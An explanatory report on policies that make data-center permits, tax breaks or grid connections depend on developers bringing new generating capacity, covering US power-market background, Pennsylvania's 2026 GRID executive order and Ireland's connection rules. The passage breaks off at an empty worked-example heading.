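# Requiring data centers to bring new power supply before they get permits or tax breaks

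## What the proposal asks for, and how power supply normally works

A new-generation condition, usually called "bring your own generation", is a rule that makes a data center's permit, tax break or grid connection depend on the developer building or paying for new generating capacity. Suppose a developer wants to build a data center that will draw 500 megawatts (MW) of power. Ordinarily the developer asks the local electric utility for a connection and leaves it to others to make sure enough power plants exist. Under a new-generation condition, the developer must show where 500 MW of new supply will come from before getting approval. The source could be a gas plant on the site or a contract to buy power from a plant that has not been built yet.

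The idea has gained ground because data centers take less time to build than the power plants and lines that serve them. A US data center takes 18 to 24 months to build, but the wait for a grid connection is three to seven years, according to *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci and colleagues, 2025). Total demand is also large. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing for the US Congress, cites a federal study that put data centers at 4.7 percent of US electricity use in 2024 and projected 9.5 to 15.3 percent by 2030. Such projections may be too high. The briefing also cites an investment bank's estimate that only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two will open on time.

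### Who decides to build a power plant

In the early 1900s, US states gave electric utilities monopolies over fixed territories. According to CoBank's *Reimagining service obligations in an age of mighty prosumers*, a utility could recover its costs plus a reasonable profit, and in return it had to serve everyone at rates a regulator approved. Most utilities then owned the power plants, the high-voltage transmission lines and the local distribution wires. Where that model survives, the utility plans power plants for all its customers together, and the state regulator decides which costs go into their rates.

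Many states broke up this arrangement in the 1990s and early 2000s. In those states, investors build a plant when they expect market prices to repay them. A regional grid operator runs the markets. The largest operator, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM also holds capacity auctions, which pay generators for promising to be available in a future period. High prices should attract new plants, but the response can be slow. PJM's July 2026 auction hit its price cap and still fell 6,831 MW short of the reliability requirement, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. A PJM executive told reporters that "possibly about 500 megawatts" of the winning capacity came from new or upgraded plants, according to Power Magazine.

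The utility's side of the old bargain is the duty to serve. *Modernizing the utility duty to serve in an era of electrification* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes it as a legal obligation to provide safe, reliable and reasonably priced electricity to customers in the utility's territory. This duty remained after the utilities were broken up. The local utility must still supply customers who choose no other seller, while competing sellers, as CoBank notes, can pick the customers they want. A utility may therefore have to serve a new data center without owning any power plants, while the companies that own plants may have no duty to serve any particular customer.

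Requiring new generation first would limit this duty, because a customer who is willing to pay could be refused service or made to wait. Some legislatures have begun to loosen the duty directly. The enrolled text of the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend and reenact § 56-234* (2026) keeps the general obligation but, from July 2027, would let electricity distributors delay service when generation or transmission is short. Utah Code's *Qualified electric utility service obligations* (2025) goes further for large loads, meaning customers big enough to fall under special grid rules. A Utah utility need not serve such a customer if it cannot meet the requested date or if the utility and customer cannot agree on terms. Neither provision requires a developer to build anything, but both weaken the claim that a utility must obtain the power.

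### Why one customer can raise everyone's bills

The US grid has spare power for most hours of the year. Planners size it for the few hours of highest demand, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights, and a data center that runs through those hours adds to the peak. *Data Center Energy Impacts and State Responses* (Fitzpatrick 2025), written for Connecticut's legislature, describes how the cost reaches other customers. Where utilities own the power plants, the cost of new ones goes into general rates. Where markets set the price, it rises when demand grows and supply doesn't. Customers in general also typically pay for transmission upgrades. If the data center closes or never arrives, they may have to cover the stranded cost, which is the unpaid part of the cost of whatever the utility built for it.

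A new customer can raise capacity costs for everyone in a region, because in a capacity auction such as PJM's, a higher clearing price applies to all the capacity the region buys. For example, if a region buys 100,000 MW and a new 500 MW customer raises the price by $10 per megawatt per day, the yearly bill rises by 100,000 × $10 × 365, or $365 million. The new customer, with about half a percent of the demand, pays less than $2 million of that.

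Special tariffs (schedules of rates and terms) for large customers are a more common remedy than requiring new generation. Duke Deep Tech counted at least 65 such tariffs in place or under consideration across 34 states by December 2025. They can make a data center pay for its own connection and post security in case it leaves early. Unlike a requirement for new generation, they do not by themselves add a power plant, so the regional shortage remains.

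But bills do not always rise. Lawson and colleagues report research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory which found that electricity prices generally fell between 2019 and 2025 in the states with the most data center growth. One likely reason is that utilities spread the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. That works while there is spare capacity, so the finding may not apply to a region that has run out.

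### The choices every such rule makes

Some rules for large electricity customers do not require them to build or fund new generation. For example, Texas passed a law in 2025 that, according to NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*, aims to allocate transmission costs, protect reliability, improve demand forecasts and make large customers share in emergency cuts.

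A true new-generation condition has to specify which approval depends on the new supply. A developer cannot lawfully proceed without a building or environmental permit, though constitutional law limits what US governments may demand in exchange for one. Losing a tax break only makes the project more expensive, which a rich company may accept. Refusing a grid connection stops only developers who need the grid. According to Orrick's *Powering Data Centers* (2025), developers in parts of Europe must already secure new storage or dispatchable generation (plants that can raise or lower output on instruction) to qualify for a connection.

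A policy can also reward data centers for bringing new supply instead of requiring it. *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers* (Walsh, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mandatory schemes, which deny service until the customer shows it has procured capacity, from voluntary ones, which offer a quicker connection or better rates. The paper describes speed as one of the strongest inducements a voluntary scheme can offer.

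Rules can also differ on who owns the new plant. A rule can require the developer to build it, or it can accept a power purchase agreement, a contract under which a plant delivers electricity to the grid and the data center draws from the grid in a separate transaction. The utility can also act as an intermediary. RMI's *New Ways to Power Data Centers and Other Large Energy Users* describes tariffs under which a customer funds a plant outside the utility's normal planning and takes power on different terms; Google used one in Nevada to procure geothermal supply. The law firm Nelson Mullins warns that state utility laws can restrict direct purchase, so it is not available everywhere.

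Distance matters because the grid can face two kinds of constraint. Brancucci and colleagues distinguish a generation constraint, where the region lacks enough dependable power plants, from a transmission constraint, where the lines cannot carry more power to the site. A new plant 300 miles away may ease the generation constraint but not the transmission constraint. A strict rule would therefore require a plant on the site or within the same deliverability area, the part of the grid from which power can reach the customer without hitting a transmission limit.

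A requirement that the plant be new is the hardest term to enforce. Fitzpatrick points out that if a data center contracts with an existing nuclear plant, everyone else has less power to buy. Walsh and colleagues describe the regulator's problem as distinguishing additional supply from supply that has only moved between customers. Regulators can easily check when a plant opened, but it is much harder to establish whether it would have opened anyway, or whether an old plant would have closed without the data center's money.

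If the plant must be running before the data center opens, the developer bears the risk of delay. Lawson and colleagues estimate that a gas plant takes one to three years to build, depending on permits and equipment, so a finished data center could stand idle for a year or more. If the developer only needs a signed contract for the power, other customers face the shortage when the plant is late. For temporary shortages, Walsh and colleagues favor a compromise that lets the data center open early if it commits to curtailment, which means cutting its draw from the grid when told to. They would also exempt customers who make that commitment permanently, or count it toward the capacity those customers owe, reasoning that a load that disappears at peak demand needs no plant to serve it.

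### Energy, capacity and accredited capacity

The amount of generation needed to match 500 MW of demand depends on whether the rule counts energy or capacity. Energy is electricity delivered over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). Capacity is the ability to deliver power at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW). A data center that draws a steady 500 MW uses 500 × 8,760 hours, or 4.38 million MWh, in a year. Solar farms rated at 2,000 MW would generate the same amount if they averaged a quarter of full output, but they would generate nothing at night. Their owner would therefore satisfy a rule that counts yearly energy but not one that counts capacity.

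Even gas plants can't always deliver their rated output, because they break down and sometimes lose their fuel supply in cold weather. Grid operators therefore use accredited capacity, the share of a plant's rated output that they count on at times of shortage. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* gives this share as a percentage for each type of plant (ELCC stands for effective load carrying capability). A combined-cycle gas plant, which uses its exhaust heat to generate more power, has a rating of 75 percent, so meeting 500 MW of demand takes about 667 MW of rated output (500 ÷ 0.75).

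| Type of plant | PJM rating, 2028/29 | PJM rating, 2029/30 | Plant needed for 500 MW at the 2029/30 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% | 521 MW |
| Gas combined cycle | 78% | 75% | 667 MW |
| Gas combustion turbine | 67% | 59% | 847 MW |
| Four-hour battery storage | 59% | 57% | 877 MW |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 37% | 1,351 MW |
| Solar with tracking | 10% | 7% | 7,143 MW |

The 2,000 MW of solar that matched the data center's yearly energy would count as 140 MW here. These figures exclude any reserve margin, the extra capacity planners hold in case of breakdowns and forecasting errors. A 10 percent margin would raise the combined-cycle figure to 733 MW.

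The ratings also change from year to year. A developer who relied on PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* would have planned 746 MW of combustion turbines for the same data center. Under the next year's rating, those turbines count for 440 MW. A rule that requires only "500 MW of new capacity" does not specify whether the developer must then make up the difference.

### On-site, behind-the-meter and islanded supply

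Most data centers buy from the local utility and take the same mix of power as its other customers. The alternatives go by overlapping terms. An "on-site" plant stands on the data center's own site, while a plant "behind the meter" is connected on the customer's side of the utility meter and serves the data center directly, sometimes over a private line from the property next door. A data center with a plant behind the meter can keep its grid connection, draw on it when the plant is down and perhaps sell surplus power back. In PJM, a data center connected to a plant that also connects to the grid is called a "co-located load". The law firm Blank Rome (2026) describes new forms of service for these customers if they limit what they take from the transmission system.

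An islanded data center has no connection to the public grid. It adds nothing to the region's peak demand, but it has no other plants to rely on if its own fail. A 500 MW data center with 100 MW generators would need five to carry its load, a sixth to cover a breakdown, and a seventh in case one broke down while another was under maintenance. Walsh and colleagues explain that under Utah law, a customer that takes its power from a closed private system has no right to service from the utility, even for backup.

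Lawson and colleagues use "bring your own generation" only for behind-the-meter plants, but many schemes with that name also allow plants elsewhere on the grid. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), data centers worldwide had about 2,000 MW of on-site gas generation running in March 2026 and about 114,000 MW planned.

### Who can impose such a rule in the United States

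Authority in the US is split among three levels of government. Cities and counties control land use. Data Center Frontier's *BYOP Moves to the Center of Data Center Strategy* reports that county commissioners in Wyoming approved an AI campus tied to 2,700 MW of new gas generation. States regulate retail service and decide what kinds of power plants may be built and where. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power sales and interstate transmission, including the terms on which large generators connect, though most of Texas is outside its jurisdiction. Who regulates the connection of very large customers to transmission lines is disputed. According to the law firm Pillsbury, regulators long treated even steel mills and refineries as retail customers under state oversight. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy proposed that FERC regulate new connections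 above 20 MW. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the regional grid operators it oversees to justify their rules for large customers or propose changes. The law firm Linklaters points out that these orders impose no requirements on utilities outside the regional operators' territories.

A rule adopted at one level of government can therefore fail at another. When the governors of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and Virginia proposed faster approvals for data centers that bring their own generation, National Law Review's *Data Centers in the Mid-Atlantic Face a New Legal Frontier* (2025) argued that the plan would need changes to PJM's federally supervised rules, to state utility law and to plant permitting, since a growing number of counties block wind, solar and battery projects. Walsh and colleagues advise states to base any condition on their authority over retail electric service, which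 they should keep whatever FERC decides about grid connections. Even then, because a state shares its capacity market with its neighbors, its residents can still pay the shortage price if data centers across the border bring no new supply.

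## Pennsylvania: environmental permits and a sales tax exemption

Pennsylvania requires data center developers to add new generating capacity if they want faster environmental permits and a sales tax exemption. Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, imposed the requirement by executive order on August 18, 2026, after the state Senate declined to act on a bill. A developer who signs an agreement with the state must match a data center's full peak demand with new capacity. A developer who refuses can still get the permits but waits longer and cannot claim the exemption.

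### From a voluntary certificate to an executive order

Shapiro announced the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards in his budget address on February 3, 2026. They were voluntary at that stage, and companies that followed them would receive "speed and certainty" in permitting and access to tax credits, NewtownPANow (2026) reported. Pennsylvania's economic development department (DCED) published the full text, *The Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*, on May 27. Under the standards, a developer could apply for a certificate by making commitments on energy costs, community engagement, jobs and the environment. The certificate would give the developer access to the state's Fast Track permitting program, the sales tax exemption and special tax zones. Developers who did not want these benefits did not have to follow the standards.

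Changing the sales tax exemption required a new law, so the administration asked the legislature to amend the 2021 exemption to cover only certified projects, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Releases Full Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*. The state House had already passed HB 1834 in late March. That bill would set baseline standards for data centers, and the GRID standards borrow its clean-energy requirements. On June 24, the House passed HB 2650, which would replace the exemption with one that requires GRID certification and yearly proof of compliance, according to the Governor's Office's *Legislation to Codify Governor Shapiro's GRID Standards into Law Passes House*.

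The bill stalled in the Republican-controlled Senate. The $50.8 billion budget that Shapiro signed on July 12 also left out the tax condition, according to the law firm Babst Calland's *One Year Later* (2026). Columbia Gorge News reported Shapiro as saying that the Senate majority leader had indicated no plans to hold a vote on data center regulation. Shapiro's account of his opponents' position does not include their reasons.

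Shapiro then acted alone, giving the price of capacity as his main reason. *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) cites PJM's independent market monitor, who attributed $29.4 billion of capacity charges to data centers, or 46 percent of the total across the last four auctions.

### Getting a permit with an agreement

The order covers data centers with a peak demand above 25 MW. The permits come from the state's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP), which regulates such things as generator emissions and stormwater. A developer who accepts the GRID requirements goes through five steps:

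1. The developer sends DEP a notice that describes the project and states an intent to comply.
2. The developer meets DEP officials, lists the permits the project will need and tells them when it got, or will get, its local approvals. They also discuss an agreement based on a 33-page template.
3. The developer signs a "consent order and agreement", a negotiated contract that DEP can enforce like one of its own orders. Only then may the developer submit new permit applications on this track.
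4. DEP reviews each application as it arrives, which officials call rolling review, instead of waiting for the full set.
5. DEP issues the permits one by one, but none until the developer has shown that the project fits the local comprehensive plan and has every local zoning and subdivision approval. DEP writes the GRID requirements into the permits "to the extent permitted by law".

Using a contract probably matters legally, because an environmental agency may have no clear power to require a permit applicant to build a power plant, but a developer can agree to build one.

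Even this track is slower than the old process, which let DEP issue permits before a project had its local approvals. The order also removes all data centers from Fast Track, which was one of the rewards for certification in May. The main benefit of signing now is avoiding the longer wait that the order creates for developers who don't sign.

### Getting a permit without one

If a developer declines to sign, under paragraph 1(c) of the order DEP does not begin its review until the project has all its local approvals and any authorization it needs to withdraw water or discharge wastewater. DEP then issues no permit until it has received and reviewed every application the project requires. The state's guarantees on permit processing times do not apply.

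Local approval and environmental permitting can each take several years, according to *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Makes Consent Agreements Key*, an analysis by Bockis, Dixon and Witmer from the law firm Saul Ewing. If each takes two years, a developer who signs can pursue both at once and start building after about two years, while one who declines needs about four.

Few projects were far enough along to avoid the new process. The administration counted more than 100 projects in public databases, 58 of which were in talks with DEP (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply*, 2026). Of those 58, 15 had applied for at least one permit, including five that had every permit they needed for a first phase. The other 43 had not applied for any. (The order gives a figure of 20 facilities with applications, perhaps because one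 project can include several.) Bockis and colleagues point out that projects with applications already under review are partly covered too, because the order applies to any application they file after August 18.

Robinson's *DEP Update*, a slide presentation from the department, states that the order does not apply to "related non-data center infrastructure". This exemption may cover a separate power plant built to serve the data center. If so, the plant's permits would not have to wait for the data center's local approvals.

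### Whether the requirements are binding

The order does not oblige developers to sign an agreement to meet the requirements, although an agreement binds any developer who signs one. Paragraph 1(c) covers applicants who have not signed. The administration's press release also describes this route, but only after announcing that DEP would evaluate applications "only if developers have made a legally binding commitment" to meet the requirements. Columbia Gorge News likewise reported that the order made the standards "legally binding requirements" for developers in the state.

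Commentators disagree about whether the process is mandatory. Fox Rothschild's *Pennsylvania Imposes Mandatory Guidelines on Data Center Development* advises that developers must sign before DEP will review any application, but paragraph 1(c) contradicts this. The environmental groups PennFuture and Fair Shake call the process voluntary in PennFuture's *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order*. DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania executive order establishes state compliance framework* (2026) takes a middle position, describing the standards as "functional permitting conditions".

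PennFuture's reading fits the text of the order, but DLA Piper's may describe its effect. PennFuture estimates that a data center loses millions of dollars in revenue for each day it doesn't operate. Even at $1 million a day, a two-year delay would cost $730 million. But a slow permit causes that loss only if it is what is holding the project up. A developer who must wait five years for a grid connection loses little if the permits take four, and so has less reason to sign. The order therefore puts the most pressure on developers who could get power quickly.

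The order does not give towns a veto over data centers either, although Columbia Gorge News reported that it did. According to PennFuture, Pennsylvania law requires each municipality to allow every kind of land use somewhere within its borders, and the order cannot change that. A town can enforce its zoning rules on a data center, and DEP will now wait for the town's decision.

The order could also affect developers who don't sign. It directs the governor's energy lawyer to urge the state's utility commission to adopt a rule for grid emergencies. Under the rule, utilities would have to cut off data centers before other customers, unless a data center had secured new capacity for all its demand. The governor can argue for this rule, but only the commission can adopt it. PJM has proposed a similar plan for the whole region.

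### The power a developer must bring

The May standards require a developer to "build, bring, or buy" enough capacity to meet the new demand and to pay its full cost. The capacity must come from "new or otherwise incremental" generation, which seems to allow an enlarged or restarted plant. It must also grow on the same schedule as the data center. A project that draws 100 MW in its first year and 500 MW in its fourth would need 100 MW of new capacity at the start and another 400 MW by year four.

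The template agreement adds a second test. According to Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's detailed account of the template, the developer must secure both enough incremental capacity to meet full peak demand and enough incremental energy to cover a year's consumption. The May text does not specify whether capacity counts at its rated or accredited value. If it counts at its accredited value, a 500 MW data center would need a combined-cycle gas plant 167 MW larger.

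The template requires the new supply to be in the same PJM deliverability area as the data center, unless the developer can demonstrate firm delivery from a plant elsewhere. How much this exception weakens the condition depends on what proof DEP accepts.

From 2027, 10 percent of the electricity a data center uses each year must be "clean firm energy" from within Pennsylvania. The share rises to 14.5 percent in 2030 and 32 percent in 2035. For a data center that draws a steady 500 MW, 32 percent is about 1.4 million MWh a year, or the output of a 160 MW plant running continuously. A developer who falls short can make an alternative compliance payment instead, so this part of the condition works more like a charge than a ban. The remaining 68 percent could come from gas in 2035.

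Published accounts differ on which plants qualify. Bockis and colleagues define clean firm energy as renewables or battery storage. PennFuture gives as examples nuclear, hydroelectric and geothermal plants, and fossil fuel plants that capture their carbon. The May press release refers to "dispatchable" clean resources, which supports PennFuture's definition, since solar and wind farms are not dispatchable. The difference could be expensive, because a developer can build a solar farm much faster than a nuclear plant.

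Under the May text, a developer who signs must also pay all transmission, distribution and network upgrade costs that the data center causes "in whole or in part", if those costs apply directly to its service or would not have arisen without its demand. If a utility rebuilds a line because of the data center and nearby homes also benefit, the developer pays. According to Morgan Lewis, a developer can show compliance through a utility contract with terms at least as strict as the state commission's model tariff for large customers. Developers who don't sign follow the utility's ordinary rules and might negotiate milder terms, according to PennFuture.

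In addition to meeting the agreement's electricity terms, a signatory has to invest at least $250 million, create 200 construction jobs and 50 permanent ones, install air-quality monitors, limit the use of backup generators and offer local governments a community benefit agreement.

### Verification and penalties

Under the May standards, a developer submits an energy plan with its application. Before the data center opens, the developer also submits a report, which must show that changes to the plan have not raised other customers' costs, and it confirms this again every year. The administration also promised "third-party-validated documentation". These checks can establish that a plant exists and who paid for it, but they are less suited to showing that nobody would have built it anyway.

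Accounts of the penalties differ by a factor of several hundred for a large project. Morgan Lewis describes fines of $25,000 to $100,000 *per megawatt* per day for breaking the core energy terms, and $25,000 per day for other violations. For 500 MW of rated capacity, the energy fines would be $12.5 million to $50 million a day. Bockis and colleagues and PennFuture give $25,000 to $100,000 per day, with no mention of megawatts. The smaller fine would matter little to a company that earns millions of dollars a day from the site. The template gives the amounts in brackets, to be settled project by project.

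DEP can also treat a violation as a breach of a departmental order and remove the project from the preferred permitting track. Under the template, the developer gives up the right to challenge the agreement's content. These terms should outlast the governor's order, which a later governor could rescind.

### The tax exemption

The tax condition is stricter than the permit condition because developers have no alternative way to meet it. Morgan Lewis reports that the Department of Revenue has already revised its guidelines. Since August 18, every applicant for the exemption has had to include a signed agreement with DEP, and the department may revoke a certificate and recover the tax if a project later fails to comply. The order sets no 25 MW threshold for the tax condition and does not expressly protect the 14 locations that already hold certificates.

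The exemption covers computer equipment bought for a certified data center. The administration projects that it would cost the state more than $517 million a year by the 2030–31 fiscal year if left unchanged. At Pennsylvania's 6 percent sales tax rate, that is the tax on about $8.6 billion of equipment a year. A developer that gives up the exemption pays $60 million in tax for every $1 billion it spends on servers, including replacements.

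The legal basis for the tax condition is open to question. In May the administration asked the legislature to change the law to allow this condition. In August it relied instead on the Department of Revenue's existing authority to prescribe forms and procedures for the program. A developer who met the terms of the 2021 statute but had no agreement could argue that this authority does not let the department add a power supply requirement.

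### Supporters, critics and legal doubts

Construction unions backed the order. Rob Bair, president of the Pennsylvania State Building and Construction Trades Council, said in the administration's press release that the state did not have to choose between construction jobs and protecting consumers. Dawone Robinson of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a national environmental group, called the order "a strong start" and said there was more to do. In the Sierra Club's *Gov. Shapiro Places Conditions on Data Center Permit Review* (2026), state director Tom Schuster praised an "enforceable mechanism" to make state-permitted data centers bring more clean power online, though it applies only to those whose developers sign.

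Other environmental groups object to the build-out itself. In February, NewtownPANow named Megan McDonough, the state director of Food & Water Watch, among its critics. Her group has called for a national halt to new data centers. Shapiro has not gone that far. Meyer (2026) wrote in *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* that the order "isn't a moratorium". The administration says Pennsylvania should remain open to companies that accept its terms.

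The Better Path Coalition (2026), a Pennsylvania environmental group, sent Shapiro a list of objections on August 26. The group argued that local governments already controlled land use, and asked whether the order would protect towns from developers' lawsuits. It objected that DEP would spend public money reviewing projects that towns might later reject. It also warned that DEP could issue permits as soon as a town approved a project, forcing residents to appeal both decisions at once. PennFuture sees an advantage in requiring the town's approval first, because a developer can no longer obtain state permits and then use them to press local officials.

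The coalition also suspects that the policy favors gas. The order directs DEP to speed up permits for "clean, reliable, affordable" generation, and the coalition points out that Shapiro's earlier energy plan counted natural gas as clean. The clean-energy share partly addresses this concern, but it applies only to developers who sign. The coalition also alleges that the state's economic development secretary emailed Amazon on the morning of the February budget address to say that the GRID standards would be voluntary. The standards were voluntary then, and developers can still decline to sign.

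Developers' lawyers worry mostly about time. Morgan Lewis warns that delays may lead some companies to reconsider investing in Pennsylvania. Bockis and colleagues add that funding for large projects often depends on key environmental permits, and that work such as grading a site may now have to wait. The administration intends to deter some projects. The order describes most proposals as speculative, with no company identified to use the data center. A long wait may discourage speculators, but it can also delay a serious developer who objects to one term in the agreement.

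A court could strike down all or part of the order. "The question of the governor's authority isn't necessarily set," John Quigley, a former head of DEP, says in the Altoona Mirror's *New Shapiro order could face challenges* (2026). Bockis and colleagues point out that some permitting programs require DEP to act within a fixed time, and that the order cannot override state law. If DEP refused to start reviewing an application and rejected it for that reason, the developer could challenge the rejection. No court appears to have ruled on this. A ruling against the slower track would also weaken the agreements, because avoiding that track is much of what a developer gains by signing.

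### The first agreements

Amazon and QTS, a data center developer, agreed to the requirements on December 4, according to Jad (2026) in *Developers, including Amazon, are aligning with Shapiro's data center requirements*. Jad suggests that Amazon's decision could set the standard for any projects it builds in western Pennsylvania.

Details of the agreements come from AiSeek's *Amazon and QTS sign GRID agreements for four Pennsylvania data center projects* (2026), an automated news summary and so a weaker source than the order or the template. It reports that Amazon signed for three projects and QTS for one. Both companies must pay for the new generation and infrastructure their projects require, and every site must get at least 32 percent of its power from clean sources by 2036. A violation can bring a fine of $25,000 a day. If that rate also covers the energy terms, the state accepted a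 far smaller penalty than the per-megawatt fines that Morgan Lewis describes. All four projects have local approval but still need state permits.

Only two of the four, Amazon's in Kline Township and QTS's in Salem Township, must rely on new generation instead of the existing grid. Amazon's other two sites, in Salem and Falls Townships, are part of a $20 billion investment that Shapiro announced in 2025, and Amazon had contracts to buy power for them before the order. For those sites, Amazon pledged $300 million over five years to lower bills for customers of two utilities, PECO and PPL.

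An addendum to the template can replace some of the energy terms for projects that had applied for a permit and signed a binding utility agreement by August 18. Amazon's payment looks like such an arrangement, though AiSeek does not link the two. If it is, the state accepted money for customers instead of at least some new capacity at two of the first four sites. The payment would lower bills without easing the regional shortage. Amazon has 60 days to give DEP a plan for spending it.

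## Ireland: a grid connection only with matching generation

In Ireland, a data center above a small size can connect to the grid only if its developer brings new supply. A Pennsylvania developer, by contrast, can turn down the state's terms and wait longer for permits. Going off-grid in Ireland is also difficult, because in 2022 the government opposed off-grid data centers that run mainly on fossil fuels. Developers must comply with that policy to connect to the gas network, according to a ministerial reply published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2024).

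### Why Ireland acted

Data centers accounted for 22 percent of Ireland's electricity demand in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015, according to the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), which regulates the country's electricity and gas networks. The 2024 share was more than four times that of the US. CRU's *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025) attributes 85 percent of the growth in demand between 2015 and 2023 to data centers. Contracts already signed would raise their share to 31 percent by 2034. The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has since heard a projection of about 35 percent by 2035.

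Most of this demand is around Dublin. The law firm Philip Lee reports that the city has 97 percent of Irish data centers, and that data centers use about half the metered electricity in Dublin and neighboring Meath. The *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) from EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, explains that the city had room for data centers because of high-voltage lines that date from the 1970s and 1980s. EirGrid considers this spare capacity largely exhausted. It has contracts with about 2,000 MW of data centers, while peak demand for the whole island, including Northern Ireland, is about 7,500 MW.

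A small grid is also easier to disturb. When voltage dips, data centers can stop drawing power almost instantly, which leaves the grid with too much generation. New power plants do not fix that problem, so EirGrid is developing separate technical rules for it.

### The 2021 direction

EirGrid's first data center policy, in 2019, already tied grid connections to new supply. According to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026), early versions of the policy guaranteed a data center its full capacity only after it had installed dispatchable generation on site.

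In November 2021 the CRU went further. It directed EirGrid and ESB Networks, which runs the local distribution grid, to judge each application on four points:

- whether the site was in a part of the grid that was already constrained
- whether the developer could bring dispatchable generation or storage to match its demand
- whether that generation could run flexibly to support the grid
- whether the data center could cut its use when asked

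The operators could make an offer only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU had said earlier that year that it did not consider a moratorium appropriate. But the direction amounted to a "de facto" moratorium, according to *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*, by the law firm William Fry. DLA Piper likewise describes a long period with few new offers. The four points did not specify how much generation would guarantee an offer, so a developer could plan a power plant and still not know whether it was enough.

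### The rules by size

On December 12, 2025, the CRU replaced the direction with a decision that sets specific amounts. It applies only to data centers, not to other large electricity users such as factories. Its thresholds are based on a site's maximum import capacity, the most power the site may draw from the grid under its contract, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a data center, 1 MVA is roughly 1 MW, and EirGrid treats the two as equal in its calculations.

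| Maximum import capacity | New dispatchable supply | New Irish renewables |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 MVA | None | None |
| 1 MVA to just under 10 MVA | Generation or storage behind the meter, equal to the import capacity after de-rating | 80% of annual demand |
| 10 MVA and above | Separately connected generation or storage, on site or nearby, equal to the import capacity after de-rating | 80% of annual demand |

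"De-rated" capacity is the Irish term for accredited capacity. Sites below 1 MVA are exempt because the CRU thought the obligation would probably be uneconomic for them. Developers cannot qualify for the exemption by splitting a large project into several small applications, and the network operators can still refuse a small site in a constrained area.

In the middle tier, the generator or battery shares the data center's grid connection. Arthur Cox (2025), a law firm, notes that this lets the data center avoid some network charges. At 10 MVA and above, the plant needs its own connection. The developer can build the plant, contract with another company for one, or share one with other data centers.

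EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (2026) applies the decision to the transmission grid. A plant counts as nearby only if it is on the same stretch of grid as the data center, between two junctions where at least three lines each meet. Pennsylvania's template allows a plant anywhere in the same PJM deliverability area, which can be much larger.

A data center also cannot start up or increase its draw until enough de-rated capacity is running to cover its demand, so the developer bears the risk of delays to the plant.

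EirGrid counts a plant as new only if it is newly developed and does not already hold a capacity market contract. A plant that an investor would have built anyway can still pass if the investor signs with a data center before winning such a contract.

### Why the plant has its own meter

A power plant behind the meter mainly serves its owner. The CRU requires the larger plants to sell into the wholesale market so that they contribute to everyone's supply. Because each of these plants has a separate connection and meter, EirGrid can dispatch it like any other. On a windy night, EirGrid can leave a gas plant off while the data center draws wind power from the grid. In a shortage, it can call on the plant's full output, even if the data center is using only part of its allowance. The data center pays network charges on all the electricity it uses, because none of it comes from behind the meter.

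The plant earns money from these sales and can also earn capacity payments, but on worse terms than its competitors. It can bid only for one-year capacity contracts, and only up to the data center's import capacity. Other new plants normally get ten-year contracts, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*. The one-year limit keeps other customers from spending a decade paying for a plant whose data center never arrives, but it also makes the plant harder to finance. Philip Lee warns that if market income falls short, the data center's own customers may bear the whole cost of compliance. The law firms give no figure for that cost, though Philip Lee expects the combined requirements to make some marginal projects unviable.

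### What the developer gains and risks

A data center that complies is exempt from mandatory demand curtailment, which allows the network operators to order large customers on high-voltage connections to cut their use in a supply emergency and to disconnect those that do not respond in time. William Fry points out that all customers, including exempt data centers, may still lose power if the operators have to shed load to save the grid.

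If the plant performs badly, the operators can reduce the data center's import capacity or make its connection "non-firm", which means they no longer guarantee the supply. EirGrid compares each plant with the usual outage rate for its type. If that rate is 10 percent, the plant should be available for about 329 days a year. If the plant closes or its owner withdraws, the data center must reduce its draw until a replacement is running. A developer who fails to do this can lose the connection.

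These penalties are probably harder to ignore than Pennsylvania's fines, because a company cannot run its servers without electricity.

### The renewable requirement

Every data center of 1 MVA or more must also match at least 80 percent of its annual demand with electricity from new renewable plants in the Republic of Ireland. The developer can build wind or solar farms or sign power purchase agreements with companies that do. Plants that are already operating or supported by state subsidy schemes do not count, a restriction similar to the European Union's additionality test for hydrogen. An old wind farm can qualify if its owner fully replaces it.

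The developer must name the renewable projects in its application and report on them every year. It has six years from the day the data center starts drawing power to reach the 80 percent figure, which EirGrid first tests in year seven. If the data center falls short, EirGrid can reduce its import capacity to the level that the renewables support, or end the contract.

Because this requirement counts energy over a year, a data center can meet it with wind power and still draw on gas plants whenever the wind drops.

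### A worked example

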